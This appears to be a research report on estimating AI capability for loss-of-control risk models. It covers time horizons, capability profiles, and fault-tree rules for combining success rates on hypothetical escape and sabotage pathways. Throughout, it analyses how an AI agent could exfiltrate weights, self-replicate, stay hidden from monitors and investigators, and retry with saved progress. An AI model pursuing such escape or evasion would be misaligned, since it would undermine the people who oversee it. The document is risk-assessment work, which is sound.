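These ratios describe models from 2025 and are probably out of date. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR describes AI capabilities as "jagged" and still expects horizons on economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

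A large gap between skills may give less protection than it seems to. If one skill's horizon is 50 times shorter than another's and doubles every four months, it needs about 5.6 doublings to reach the other's present level, which takes 23 months. This agrees with METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind. If both horizons keep doubling at the same rate, the weaker skill will reach each level about two years after the stronger one.

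If two capabilities improve at different rates, the gap between them changes. Over two years, a time horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months, as in self-driving, grows about 2.3-fold. Nobody knows which of these patterns stealth or strategic judgement will follow. METR had little data on skills with short horizons and could not say whether such skills usually catch up or stagnate.

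A time horizon is not a sensible measure of some skills. METR excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if, for more than half of the models, doubling a task's length raised the odds of failure by less than a factor of 1.28. On video questions, for example, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7% for videos under two minutes and still 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Persuasion may be similar, because convincing an engineer in two minutes could be harder than doing it in two hours. For persuasion, an evaluator should probably report how often a model persuades a specified kind of person and how much time it had, rather than a time horizon.

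Even where horizons work, they leave out knowledge of a particular workplace. METR says a model's horizon is closer to what a new hire or outside contractor could accomplish than to what an experienced employee could. An agent hiding inside a company would need to know, for example, which records staff actually read. It might learn this over months of ordinary work, in which case a test that starts it in an unfamiliar environment would underestimate its abilities.

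### Differences in reliability

A model can also be uneven within a single skill, completing long tasks sometimes but only short ones reliably. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the tasks models could complete with an 80% success rate were roughly one-fifth as long as those they could complete with a 50% success rate.

The time-horizon curve gives the same result. If h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope when task length is measured in doublings, the horizon at success rate p is

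h(p) = h × 2^(−ln(p / (1 − p)) / β)

METR's average slope for software tasks was about 0.6. The table uses that value for a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours |
| 95% | 32 minutes |
| 99% | 5 minutes |

The last two rows are rough because they extrapolate well beyond the success rates that evaluators usually report, but they still show how much shorter the relevant horizon becomes when a single mistake would alert the staff.

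Two models with the same 50% horizon can also differ in reliability. If its slope were 1 instead of 0.6, the model in the table could do 40-minute tasks at 99% reliability, rather than 5-minute tasks. Comparing only the 50% horizons would miss this eightfold difference, which could determine whether an attempt went unnoticed.

### Whether skills are moving apart

A general index will become less useful if models increasingly specialise. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for specialisation by measuring how much of the variation in test scores a single component could explain. He used five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding. The component explained 92% of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77% among seven released over the next six months. Because each period was short, general improvement over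 time is unlikely to explain much of the difference.

Krakauer attributes the decline to developers trying different designs, such as models trained to reason at length or specialised for code. Among four models released after September 2024, the share on a four-benchmark set was only 64%. But four models are too few for a statistical test, and no second component was significant in any of the larger groups.

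The benchmarks could also explain part of the decline. Average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two main periods. As scores approach the maximum, the real differences between models shrink and random error makes up more of the remaining variation. That would lower the correlations even if the underlying skills were still rising together.

Krakauer also reports that, after he removed the general component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative. He interprets this as evidence that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. But his method would produce mostly negative correlations even without such trade-offs. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the general component, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average. Each model's five remaining scores must then sum to about zero, which forces the average correlation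 between benchmarks to be around −1/4, close to the −0.24 he found.

Even with the general component removed, scores on advanced mathematics and difficult science questions still rose and fell together, as did scores on coding and simple arithmetic problems. This suggests that there are groups of related skills, but it doesn't show that improving one group harms another.

A much larger study, *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), supports the existence of separate skills but does not show whether they are diverging. It analysed more than 4,000 AI models from a public leaderboard, many of them modified versions of the same few originals. It compared a statistical model that had one general factor with another that added a separate factor for each benchmark. It scored each statistical model by how often it gave a higher predicted chance of success to a correct answer than to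 a wrong one. The model with only the general factor did so 90% of the time, and the one with the added factors 95%.

Hardy and colleagues also found that larger models generally did better, but that improvement on one benchmark sometimes came with worse performance on another. Training a model after its initial development could also raise its score on one benchmark while lowering its score on another. A developer can therefore change a model's capability profile without changing its average score much.

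Ho and colleagues compared the predictions of their single-number model with actual scores. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on a benchmark that uses images. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google DeepMind optimise for different skills.

There is fairly good evidence that models have distinct capability profiles, but weak evidence that those profiles are becoming more uneven. None of these studies included stealth, persuasion or self-replication, so they can't show whether the skills most relevant to loss of control are moving away from the average.

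### General and cyber trends in 2026

AI models' cyber skills diverged from their general capabilities in 2026. Epoch AI's general index rose at its usual rate of about 14 to 16 points a year, while AISI's cyber results and Epoch AI's cyber index were both above trend.

An analyst who used only the general index would have raised the capability term by the usual amount, while one who used cyber tests would have raised it sharply. The Zero Energy network shows how large the disagreement could be. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed it, and GPT-6 Astra completed it in every finished run. METR tested Sol about three months before Astra's release, and at 15 points a year the general index rises by only about 4 points in that time.

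In Epoch's formula, a 4-point rise in the general index would take a model from 5% to 95% success only on a test with a slope of about 1.5. ARC-AGI, one of Epoch's steeper examples, has a slope of 0.21. Someone watching only the general index would therefore have had almost no warning of the change.

The Zero Energy results may, however, exaggerate how quickly cyber skill improved. Scores on a benchmark with many tasks usually rise gradually because some tasks are easier than others. Zero Energy is a single network, so getting past one difficult obstacle could take a model from no successes to complete success. AISI's time horizons draw on many exercises, so they are better evidence of a general acceleration in cyber skill, at least up to the length of the longest exercises.

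Whether the risk rose as sharply as the cyber scores depends on where attempts would otherwise have failed. If a model had to steal its weights from a well-defended developer, intrusion was probably the main obstacle, and the cyber tests were a better warning than the general index. If a rogue deployment was already running inside the company and its main problem was staying hidden, the cyber tests would have overstated the increase in risk. An analyst could use direct test results where they exist and the general index to forecast untested skills.

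### Comparing a profile with the demands of a task

A list of skill levels is useful only if the analyst knows what levels a task requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) presents a way to measure an AI system's skills and a task's requirements on the same scales.

The team wrote descriptions for 18 scales, each rating one kind of demand that a task can make, from 0 (none) to 5 or above. Eleven of the scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, knowing the limits of one's knowledge, and modelling other minds. Five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a task is and how long it takes. GPT-4o used the descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and on a sample of them its ratings agreed closely with a consensus of five people.

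To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues used only questions whose other demands were no higher than the demand they were studying. The model's ability was the demand level at which they estimated it would succeed half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge.

Unlike an ordinary benchmark score, this number should not change much when someone adds more hard questions to the test, because the model's ability stays the same. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an account of the same research, notes that one model can score above 90% on less demanding reasoning tests and below 15% on harder ones.

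Zhou and colleagues illustrate the comparison with four abilities:

| | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Ability 3 | Ability 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level the model has | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.25 |
| Level the task demands | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.25 |

The model will probably fail the task because its second ability is two levels too low, even though its average ability level is well above the average the task requires. Raising its third ability from 4 to 10 would increase its average but would not help it complete the task.

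The team then tested how well the demand levels predict which questions a model will answer correctly. They trained a separate predictor for each of 15 language models and compared it with two alternatives that used the questions' text. The scores below mean the same as in the study by Hardy and colleagues, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Basis of the prediction | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
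|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Language model trained on the questions | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Numerical summaries of the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The demand levels' advantage was largest on unfamiliar benchmarks, which are most like the problem a risk analyst faces. A model's average score gives every question the same chance of success. A general index combined with a difficulty estimate for each question would be a stronger baseline, but these results do not compare the profile with one. Six of the dimensions predicted almost as well as the full set, so a useful profile may not need many dimensions.

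Predictions were less accurate for the strongest reasoning models on new benchmarks. The prediction score for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new ones. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of questions hard enough to challenge such models. Loss-of-control assessments usually concern the most capable systems, so they would face the same problem.

The existing scales also cover little of what an escape would require. The questions are all text, few involve interaction, and only about 300 were useful for measuring how well a model understands other minds. Evaluators would need new scales for skills such as stealth. They would also need long tasks in which other people or systems respond to what the agent does.

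An analyst could use such scales to compare an agent with each stage of a pathway. The levels below are invented, but their pattern follows METR's findings.

| | Software | Stealth | Strategic judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level the agent has | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Level needed to start a small rogue deployment | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Level needed to survive an active investigation | 4 | 4 | 4 |

This method also makes clear how affordances and safeguards enter the estimate, because they change the demands but not the agent's own levels. For example, giving the agent an administrator's password lowers the software skill it needs, while better monitoring raises the stealth it needs. The analyst would therefore have to rate the demands again whenever a company changed permissions or defences, even if the model stayed the same.

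### Filling gaps with people, tools and other models

An agent can sometimes make up for a missing skill by working with others, in which case the relevant profile is that of the group. In the best case, the group's level on each skill equals that of its most skilled member:

group level on skill i = highest level of any member on skill i

Suppose the model in the four-ability example gets help from a specialist whose levels are 0, 4, 0 and 0. The group's levels are then 1, 4, 4 and 2. The group now has the required level on the second ability, so it has about an even chance of completing a task the model would probably have failed alone. The specialist would score very low on a general index, even though it supplies what the model lacks.

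A tool can fill a gap in an agent's capabilities, just as a person or another model can. Krakauer argues that a model with a code interpreter and a web browser is a different cognitive system from the model alone. He compares testing the model without tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write. A risk assessment should therefore include the tools the deployment provides and any others the agent could plausibly obtain.

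Copies of one model share the same gaps, but models from different developers may complement each other, as the contrast between Claude and Gemini suggests. If one agent can call on several outside models, evaluating each model separately could miss what the combination can do.

A skill is hardest to get from others when the agent can't judge the result. An agent that is bad at programming can still run a program someone else wrote and see whether it works. But an agent with poor strategic judgement cannot easily tell a good plan for deceiving investigators from a bad one, and trying the plan might expose it. The skills METR found to be weak may therefore be the hardest to get from others.

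The formula doesn't work for skills that every member needs. One stealthy agent can't hide the others if they keep leaving evidence. If each member independently has a 95% chance of avoiding detection, a group of ten has a 60% chance that all of them go unnoticed, and a group of 100 has a 0.6% chance. Members also have to communicate, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, and their messages create more evidence.

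A group may also be too slow or badly coordinated to use its combined skills. For example, a persuasive agent that knows little about security may have to convince a suspicious engineer in a live conversation. A security expert could supply the answers, but only if the agent can reach the expert, explain the question and reply before the engineer becomes more suspicious. Other AI systems may also refuse to help or have monitors of their own.

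Evaluators could measure these limits by comparing an agent's success rate with and without the helpers and tools it might find in a real deployment. They should also record how often observers detect the agent or any of its helpers, because adding a helper could make the technical work more likely to succeed but lower the attempt's overall chance of success by making detection more likely.

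## Combining several skills into one term

The rule for combining several skills into one chance of success can change the result far more than better measurements of those skills would. In their playbook, Stix and colleagues chose not to address how capabilities combine.

The example below compares the rules using two invented models, A and B. Each figure is the chance that the model succeeds at a step requiring that skill, given the same affordances and safeguards.

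| | Cyber intrusion | Self-replication | Persuasion | AI research | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

AI research counts here only when it is a direct step in an attempt, such as corrupting a safety experiment, and not for its effect on how fast the other skills grow.

The next table shows six ways to combine the four figures. The symbol ∏ means the product of the terms for all the skills.

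| Rule | What it assumes | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Strength in one skill makes up for weakness in another | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Product, ∏p | The attempt needs every step, and steps fail independently | 0.0625 | 0.0043 |
| Minimum | The attempt needs every step, and success is fully correlated | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Maximum | Any one step is enough, and success is fully correlated | 0.50 | 0.95 |
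| 1 − ∏(1 − p) | Any one step is enough, and steps fail independently | 0.94 | 0.996 |
| Fault tree | The first two skills together are enough, and so are the last two | 0.44 | 0.86 |

Model B's chance of success varies more than 200-fold with the rule for combining skills, although its skills are the same in every row. The models tie on the average, A is ahead if the attempt needs every step, and B is ahead under the last three rules.

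### When an attempt needs every step

An average counts equal gains in any skill equally. Raising Model B's intrusion rate from 0.95 to 1.00 adds as much to its average as raising its research rate from 0.05 to 0.10. But if the attempt needs all four steps, the first change raises the chance of success by about 5%, while the second doubles it. An average makes more sense when several skills supply the same thing. For example, a system that needs money can get it through honest work or fraud, and only the total matters.

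Under the product rule, a zero for any one skill makes the whole term zero, so the analyst has to be sure that the pathway needs every skill on the list. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn against multiplying all the factors in a risk model without a reason specific to the pathway. For instance, a single action can have lasting consequences even if the system that took it stops running. Giving that system a zero for persistence and multiplying would wrongly reduce the risk to zero.

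Independence is harder to justify. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple counterexample in which every step succeeds if a hidden condition holds and fails otherwise. If the condition holds with probability r, each of two steps has a success rate of r. The product rule then puts the chance of completing both at r², but the true chance is r.

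Two steps could both depend on a hidden condition, such as a monitoring system being out of order, which happens on 10% of days. A model that succeeds at both steps on those days, and at neither on other days, would have a 10% chance at each step. Multiplying the two gives 1%, but the chance of completing both on the same day is 10%.

The minimum rule describes the extreme case, in which a model that gets through the hardest step would also get through all the others. Most real cases probably lie between the minimum and the product. If a shared cause decided the outcome in 30% of Model A's attempts and the steps were independent in the rest, its chance of completing all four would be 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.0625, or 19%, which is about three times the product.

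One step can also make another harder. A noisy intrusion might make employees wary and harder to persuade, which would push the true chance of completing all four steps below the product of their separate chances. An analyst who knows nothing about how the steps are related can say only that this chance is between 0 and 0.5 for Model A and between 0 and 0.05 for Model B.

An analyst can avoid assuming independence by measuring each step only in runs that completed the earlier ones:

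P(all four) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × P(4 | 1, 2 and 3)

This equation is always true. The step-by-step success rates in the Palisade replication experiment accounted for which runs reached each step. Other tests can be misleading if evaluators ignore this. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of AI agents on long security tasks, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed bad at reusing something it had obtained earlier in a task, mostly because it had not obtained anything to reuse. An analyst who used its low overall score to measure its skill at that step would have counted the earlier failures twice.

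Evaluators often start the agent partway through a task, from a state they have prepared, because reaching the later steps may otherwise take a great many runs. However, the prepared state may differ from the one an agent would reach by itself. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite Højmark and colleagues, who found that estimates built from such tests can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

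### Retries and saved progress

All these figures are for a single attempt at the steps. If the system can try again, its chance of success depends heavily on the consequences of a failure.

On a pathway that needs all four skills, Model B has about an 8% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 complete passes if every failure sends it back to the beginning. If it keeps each step it has completed and can try each one up to 20 times, its chance is about 56%. Both figures assume attempts are independent and nobody intervenes. Saved progress helps Model B so much because it no longer has to succeed at its two weak skills in the same pass.

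A model's failures in testing can be much less reassuring if it keeps its progress between attempts once deployed. In a 2024 evaluation, Phuong and colleagues gave two early Gemini models a task with four milestones. Each model tried each milestone ten times, starting from a prepared state, and failed every time. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used this record to calculate how many attempts at individual milestones a deployed model could make before one could no longer be 97.5% confident that its chance of finishing the task was at most 1%. The limit is 185 attempts if each failure sends the model back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps its progress.

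The calculation assumes that the model performs no better at any milestone in deployment than in the tests, and that it has no other route to the goal. In a real escape attempt, a stolen password would usually still work after the next step fails, but a failure that staff notice might end the whole attempt. The analyst should therefore record both how often each step fails and what happens after it does.

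### Alternative pathways and fault trees

A system may not need every skill on the list. If any one of several steps would be enough, and the system can try them all independently, it fails only if they all fail. Its chance of success is therefore 1 − ∏(1 − p), where p is the chance of success at each step. This formula makes even a mediocre system look dangerous. Model A succeeds at each of the four steps half the time, but has a 94% chance of succeeding at one or more.

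Loss of control probably falls between these extremes, with several pathways that each have several necessary steps. Fault trees are the standard tool for representing this structure. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works backwards to the combinations of smaller events that would cause it. An AND gate means that every event below it must happen, and an OR gate means that one is enough. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a 1975 American reactor safety study was the first large-scale use of fault trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure.

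Here the unwanted event is a successful attempt. In the example, one pathway is an escape, which needs intrusion and self-replication. The other is sabotage inside the company, which needs persuasion and AI research. If the pathways are independent and the system can try both, the chances of success are

Model A: 1 − (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.44

Model B: 1 − (1 − 0.95 × 0.90) × (1 − 0.10 × 0.05) = 0.86

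When an attempt needs all four skills, Model A is about 15 times as likely to succeed as Model B. When there are two pathways, Model B is about twice as likely to succeed as Model A. Model B's weak skills hardly matter then, because its strong ones are enough for an escape.

A model's chance of success depends on which skills are strong as well as how strong they are. If Model B's four rates were rearranged to 0.95 for intrusion, 0.05 for self-replication, 0.90 for persuasion and 0.10 for AI research, each pathway would contain one strong skill and one weak one, and the model's chance of success would fall from 86% to 13%. The average, product, minimum and maximum would stay the same, because none of them depends on which skill has which rate.

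*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends paying particular attention to minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the unwanted event. Each step the system completes is a failure of the defenders' safeguards, so the example's two minimal cut sets are intrusion plus self-replication, and persuasion plus AI research. Defenders would have to block at least one step in each set to make an attempt impossible. Evaluators can also use the sets to decide which skills to test together.

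The OR gate in this example assumes that a system that fails on one pathway can still try the other. If staff would shut the system down after a failed attempt, it could try only one. Model A would then have a 25% chance of success on either pathway. Model B would have about an 86% chance if it chose escape, but 43% if it chose a pathway at random. Strategic judgement, which METR found to be weak in company agents, would therefore matter even though it is not a step on either pathway.

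Pathways can also share a step. If one needs intrusion and self-replication and another needs intrusion and persuasion, a single failed intrusion blocks both. Treating the pathways as independent would give Model A a 44% chance of success. The analyst should count the intrusion only once, which gives the correct figure of 0.5 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5), or 37.5%.

### Adjusting the penalty for weak skills

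An analyst who does not know the pathways may want something between an average and a minimum. The power mean provides this with one adjustable exponent, q:

M(q) = ((p₁^q + p₂^q + … + pₙ^q) / n)^(1/q)

When q is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As q approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product. When q is −1, it is the harmonic mean, and as q falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the minimum. A weak skill lowers the result more when q is lower.

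| Exponent q | Name | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Minus infinity | Minimum | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The geometric mean ranks models in the same order as the product, but it is not the probability of completing every step. Model B's geometric mean is 0.26 and its product is 0.0043, so treating the mean as that probability would overstate it about 60-fold.

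The fault tree ranks Model B above Model A. A power mean with an exponent of 1 or less cannot reproduce that ranking, but one with an exponent above 1 can, because it gives more weight to strong skills. However, no exponent can capture which skills are needed together, so a power mean cannot replace knowledge of the pathways.

### The dispute over the AGI score

A published score shows how much the exponent can matter. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides human cognition into ten areas, including reasoning, memory and vision, weights each at 10%, and adds up the results. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%. GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

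Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that adding up the area scores lets excellence in one area hide total failure in another. He recalculates the scores with power means and proposes averaging the power mean over all exponents from −1 to 1 to get a summary score.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 27% | 58% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 0% |
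| Fourati's summary score | 7% | 24% |

Fourati's arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is one point above the published total. The other differences come from the rule for combining skills, since the models' abilities are the same in every row.

The 16% is less meaningful than it looks because it depends on an arbitrary constant unrelated to GPT-5's abilities. A geometric mean is zero if any input is zero, so GPT-5's memory score of zero should have made the result zero. To prevent this, Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth of full marks. If he had used 1% instead, GPT-5's geometric mean would have been about 39%.

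The same sensitivity affects forecasts. Fourati considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise identical. Based on the published area scores, its arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 60%, but its geometric mean would jump to about 54%. Someone who followed the geometric mean would report a breakthrough rather than the small improvement shown by the arithmetic mean.

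Fourati supports his measure by pointing out that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a hard set of visual puzzles, where two versions scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak evidence because the percentage of puzzles solved and an average of power means are different quantities, so their closeness could easily be a coincidence.

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) criticises the equal weights. If a system scored 90% on processing speed and zero on memory storage, its speed would still add 9 points to its total, although a system that cannot retain anything new is arguably not generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept this, saying that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would be functionally impaired. They recommend publishing the profile of separate scores along with the total.

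Workarounds for missing skills are a reason not to use the strict minimum of the skill scores. Hendrycks and colleagues note that current systems partly make up for their lack of long-term memory by keeping very long texts in working memory, and use search tools when they cannot reliably recall a fact. They regard these as inefficient workarounds that hide a real weakness. In a risk model, however, a workaround counts if it is good enough for the attempt. For example, an agent that keeps a file of notes about its monitors may not need long-term memory of them.

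Neither version of the score was designed to measure loss of control. Hendrycks and colleagues define a separate category, self-sustaining AI, for a system that can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. They say such systems could arrive before or after AGI. A score that penalizes every weakness could therefore understate the danger of a system that is bad at music but excellent at every skill it needs to escape.

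### Scores that are not probabilities

All the calculations for Models A and B start from probabilities of success, which evaluations rarely provide. An analyst is more likely to have a benchmark percentage for cyber intrusion, a time horizon in hours for software, and an expert's rating out of five for persuasion.

A common shortcut is to rescale every measure to run from 0 to 1 and then combine them, but the results depend on which scales the analyst chooses. For example, two more invented models, C and D, have different strengths. The table shows their time horizons on two scales, both of which assign 1 to a horizon of 40 hours. The linear scale starts at zero, while the logarithmic scale starts at one minute and rises by the same amount with each doubling.

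| | Cyber benchmark | Time horizon | Average with linear scale | Average with logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 0.60 | 4 hours | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Model D | 0.40 | 16 hours | 0.40 | 0.64 |

Model D scores higher on the linear scale and Model C on the logarithmic one. Both scales are reasonable, so the ranking depends on which one the evaluator chooses.

Sienicki and Sienicki make a related point about what they call the capability-control gap, which is AI capability minus society's capacity to control it. They say that neither quantity has an agreed measure, and that rescaling two unrelated indices to run from 0 to 1 would not make them comparable. The choice of scales and weights would affect both the size of the gap and how fast it seemed to grow. They therefore use the subtraction only as shorthand, and recommend separate requirements for different ways control could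 fail.

The product of rescaled scores can also look like a probability. Multiplying a benchmark score of 0.6 by a rating of 0.4 gives 0.24, but that does not mean the model would succeed in 24% of attempts. Huang and colleagues multiply test results into a composite score, which can rank models but does not give the chance that an attempt succeeds.

A better approach is to convert each measurement into the success rate of a named step before combining them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) calls a measurement that provides indirect evidence of risk a "key risk indicator". In the method Jackson and colleagues describe, experts use a benchmark result to estimate the probability of success at each step of a scenario. The analyst then represents their estimates as probability distributions, draws values from them many times, and calculates the risk for each draw, which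 produces a range instead of a single figure.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this to criminals and other attackers who use AI. Its models include the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the damage, and the chance of success at each relevant type of step in an attack. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how real intruders behave.

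*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes that the cyber models could draw on a standard list of attack steps and decades of attack data. Loss of control has no comparable catalogue. The study considered the cyber models' method and fault trees, then chose a method that examines how the people and machines meant to keep control could give unsafe commands. The chosen method avoids inventing probabilities, but it does not provide the number that a capability term needs.

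Expert estimates are useful only if the experts have evidence to base them on. The workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper brought together 22 specialists, who raised concerns about benchmarks on which models already score near the maximum, models that recognise when they are being tested, and inconsistent reporting. Jackson and colleagues conclude that benchmarks are more useful for showing that a capability exists than for estimating how likely a model is to succeed when using it.

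### The cost of more detail

A profile combined through pathways requires more estimates than an index, and each of them can be wrong.

The number of possible correlations between skills grows faster than the number of skills. With n parameters there are n × (n − 1) / 2 pairs, so five parameters have 10 possible correlations and ten have 45. Most current models are built on the assumption that there are none, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. A Bayesian network, a diagram of how events affect one another's probabilities, can represent these relationships. But if a step depends on ten yes-or-no conditions, a full description needs 1,024 probabilities for that step alone.

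Errors also build up along a pathway. If an analyst overestimates each step's success rate by 20%, the product is about twice the true value after four steps and about six times the true value after ten. Random errors partly cancel out, but a bias shared by every estimate does not, such as the bias from testing every step without an active defender.

Small samples make the problem worse when successes are rare. Model B's success rate at AI research is 5%, so an evaluator who ran ten trials would have a 60% chance of seeing no successes. The estimated product for all four skills would then be zero. Yet ten failures are compatible with a true rate of up to about 31%. Even if the evaluator knew the other three rates exactly, the product could be as high as 2.6%. Ten trials are far too few to justify a figure as precise as 0.43%.

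Sometimes the uncertainty has little effect on the result. In the two-pathway example, raising Model B's persuasion rate from 0.10 to 0.50 would raise its chance of success only from 85.6% to 85.9%, whereas lowering its intrusion rate from 0.95 to 0.50 would reduce that chance to 45%. An analyst with a limited budget should vary each rate in this way before deciding which skill to measure more carefully.

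Missing pathways are harder to detect, because an analyst can't find them by calculating on the existing tree. Adding a pathway never lowers the estimate, so an incomplete tree understates the risk if its other numbers are right. For example, the analyst might have overlooked a third, independent pathway on which each model has a 30% chance. Model A's true chance would then be 61% instead of 44%, and Model B's would be 90% instead of 86%.

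Some routes to loss of control may not fit a tree well. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps sudden and gradual loss of control separately, using flowcharts instead of probabilities. Chin distinguishes risks that follow a linear sequence from those that arise when small failures interact in complex systems. Passive loss of control, for example, may have no fixed order of steps whose probabilities could be multiplied. A pathway diagram can still help people decide where to intervene, even without reliable probabilities.

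### When a single index is the better estimator

Averaging the scores for several skills into a single index cancels some of the random error in the separate tests, but it also discards real differences between the skills. The index can be more accurate than a profile of separate scores if those differences are smaller than the measurement errors.

To make this exact, let each skill equal the model's general level plus a gap, with gaps of typical size τ (their standard deviation). Each of n tests measures one skill on the same scale, with an independent random error of typical size σ. The expected squared errors in estimating one skill are

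from its own test: σ²

from the average of all the tests: σ² / n + τ² × (1 − 1 / n)

The average is more accurate whenever τ is smaller than σ, no matter how many tests there are.

With ten trials per skill, the typical error in a success rate near 50% is about 16 percentage points. Each of Model B's skills is at least 40 points away from its average, so even ten trials give a much better estimate of each skill than the average does. But if a model's true rates were 45% for two skills and 55% for the other two, an evaluator would need about 75 trials of each skill before the separate results became more accurate than the average. With fewer trials, most of the measured differences between skills would be noise.

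The analyst can use both the skill's own test and the average. Under these assumptions, the most accurate estimate gives the test a weight of τ² / (τ² + σ²) and the average the rest. If the gaps are typically 10 points and the errors 16, the test gets a weight of about 28%. As the evaluator runs more trials, the error shrinks and the test's weight should increase.

This calculation assumes that the gaps are as likely to be positive as negative. If models are consistently worse at stealth than at software, their average will overstate their stealth. The analyst then has to estimate the usual difference and subtract it from the average, which requires at least some direct tests of stealth. A general index also has to be converted into a success rate for the step in question.

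An index is therefore most useful when a pathway depends on broad competence, when the relevant skills have risen together across many models, or when direct tests do not exist yet. A forecast for next year's models meets the last condition because nobody can test those models yet. Zhu's results fit this pattern for professional work, where three factors predicted held-out scores only slightly better than a single average did.

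An index can also be safer than a detailed tree with the wrong structure. If an analyst wrongly thought that an escape needed intrusion and persuasion, and that sabotage needed self-replication and AI research, they would estimate Model B's chance of success at about 14% instead of the correct 86%. Using its average of 0.50 as the chance would also be wrong, but by about half as much. For Model A, whose skills are all equal, the analyst's mistake would make no difference.

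## Published risk estimates and the capability each one rests on

Researchers and AI companies have published several estimates of loss-of-control risk, each using a different measure of capability. None of them isolates the capability term. The same figure usually also covers how likely systems are to seek power, what access they have, or how well people respond. Replacing one measure of capability with another can therefore change the estimate's assumptions about these factors as well as the chance of success.

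### Carlsmith's estimate and skill at powerful tasks

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. By an existential catastrophe he means, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. The systems he worries about have three properties:

- Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power when done at an advanced level. His examples include scientific research, engineering, military and political strategy, hacking, and persuasion.
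- Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans on the basis of a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness means that this model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining power over people.

All three are things a system can do, so his condition is a short capability profile. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, plans its moves but has no strategic awareness, because its model of the world covers only the board.

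Carlsmith then gives six premises and assigns each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
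| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities Carlsmith assigned to his premises gives about 5%. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

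The 40% for disempowerment is not a capability term. It is conditional on power-seeking having already caused more than $1 trillion of damage, so it excludes an attempt that staff stop on its first day. It also covers every such system in the world until 2070, whereas the capability term concerns an attempt by a stated system in a stated setting.

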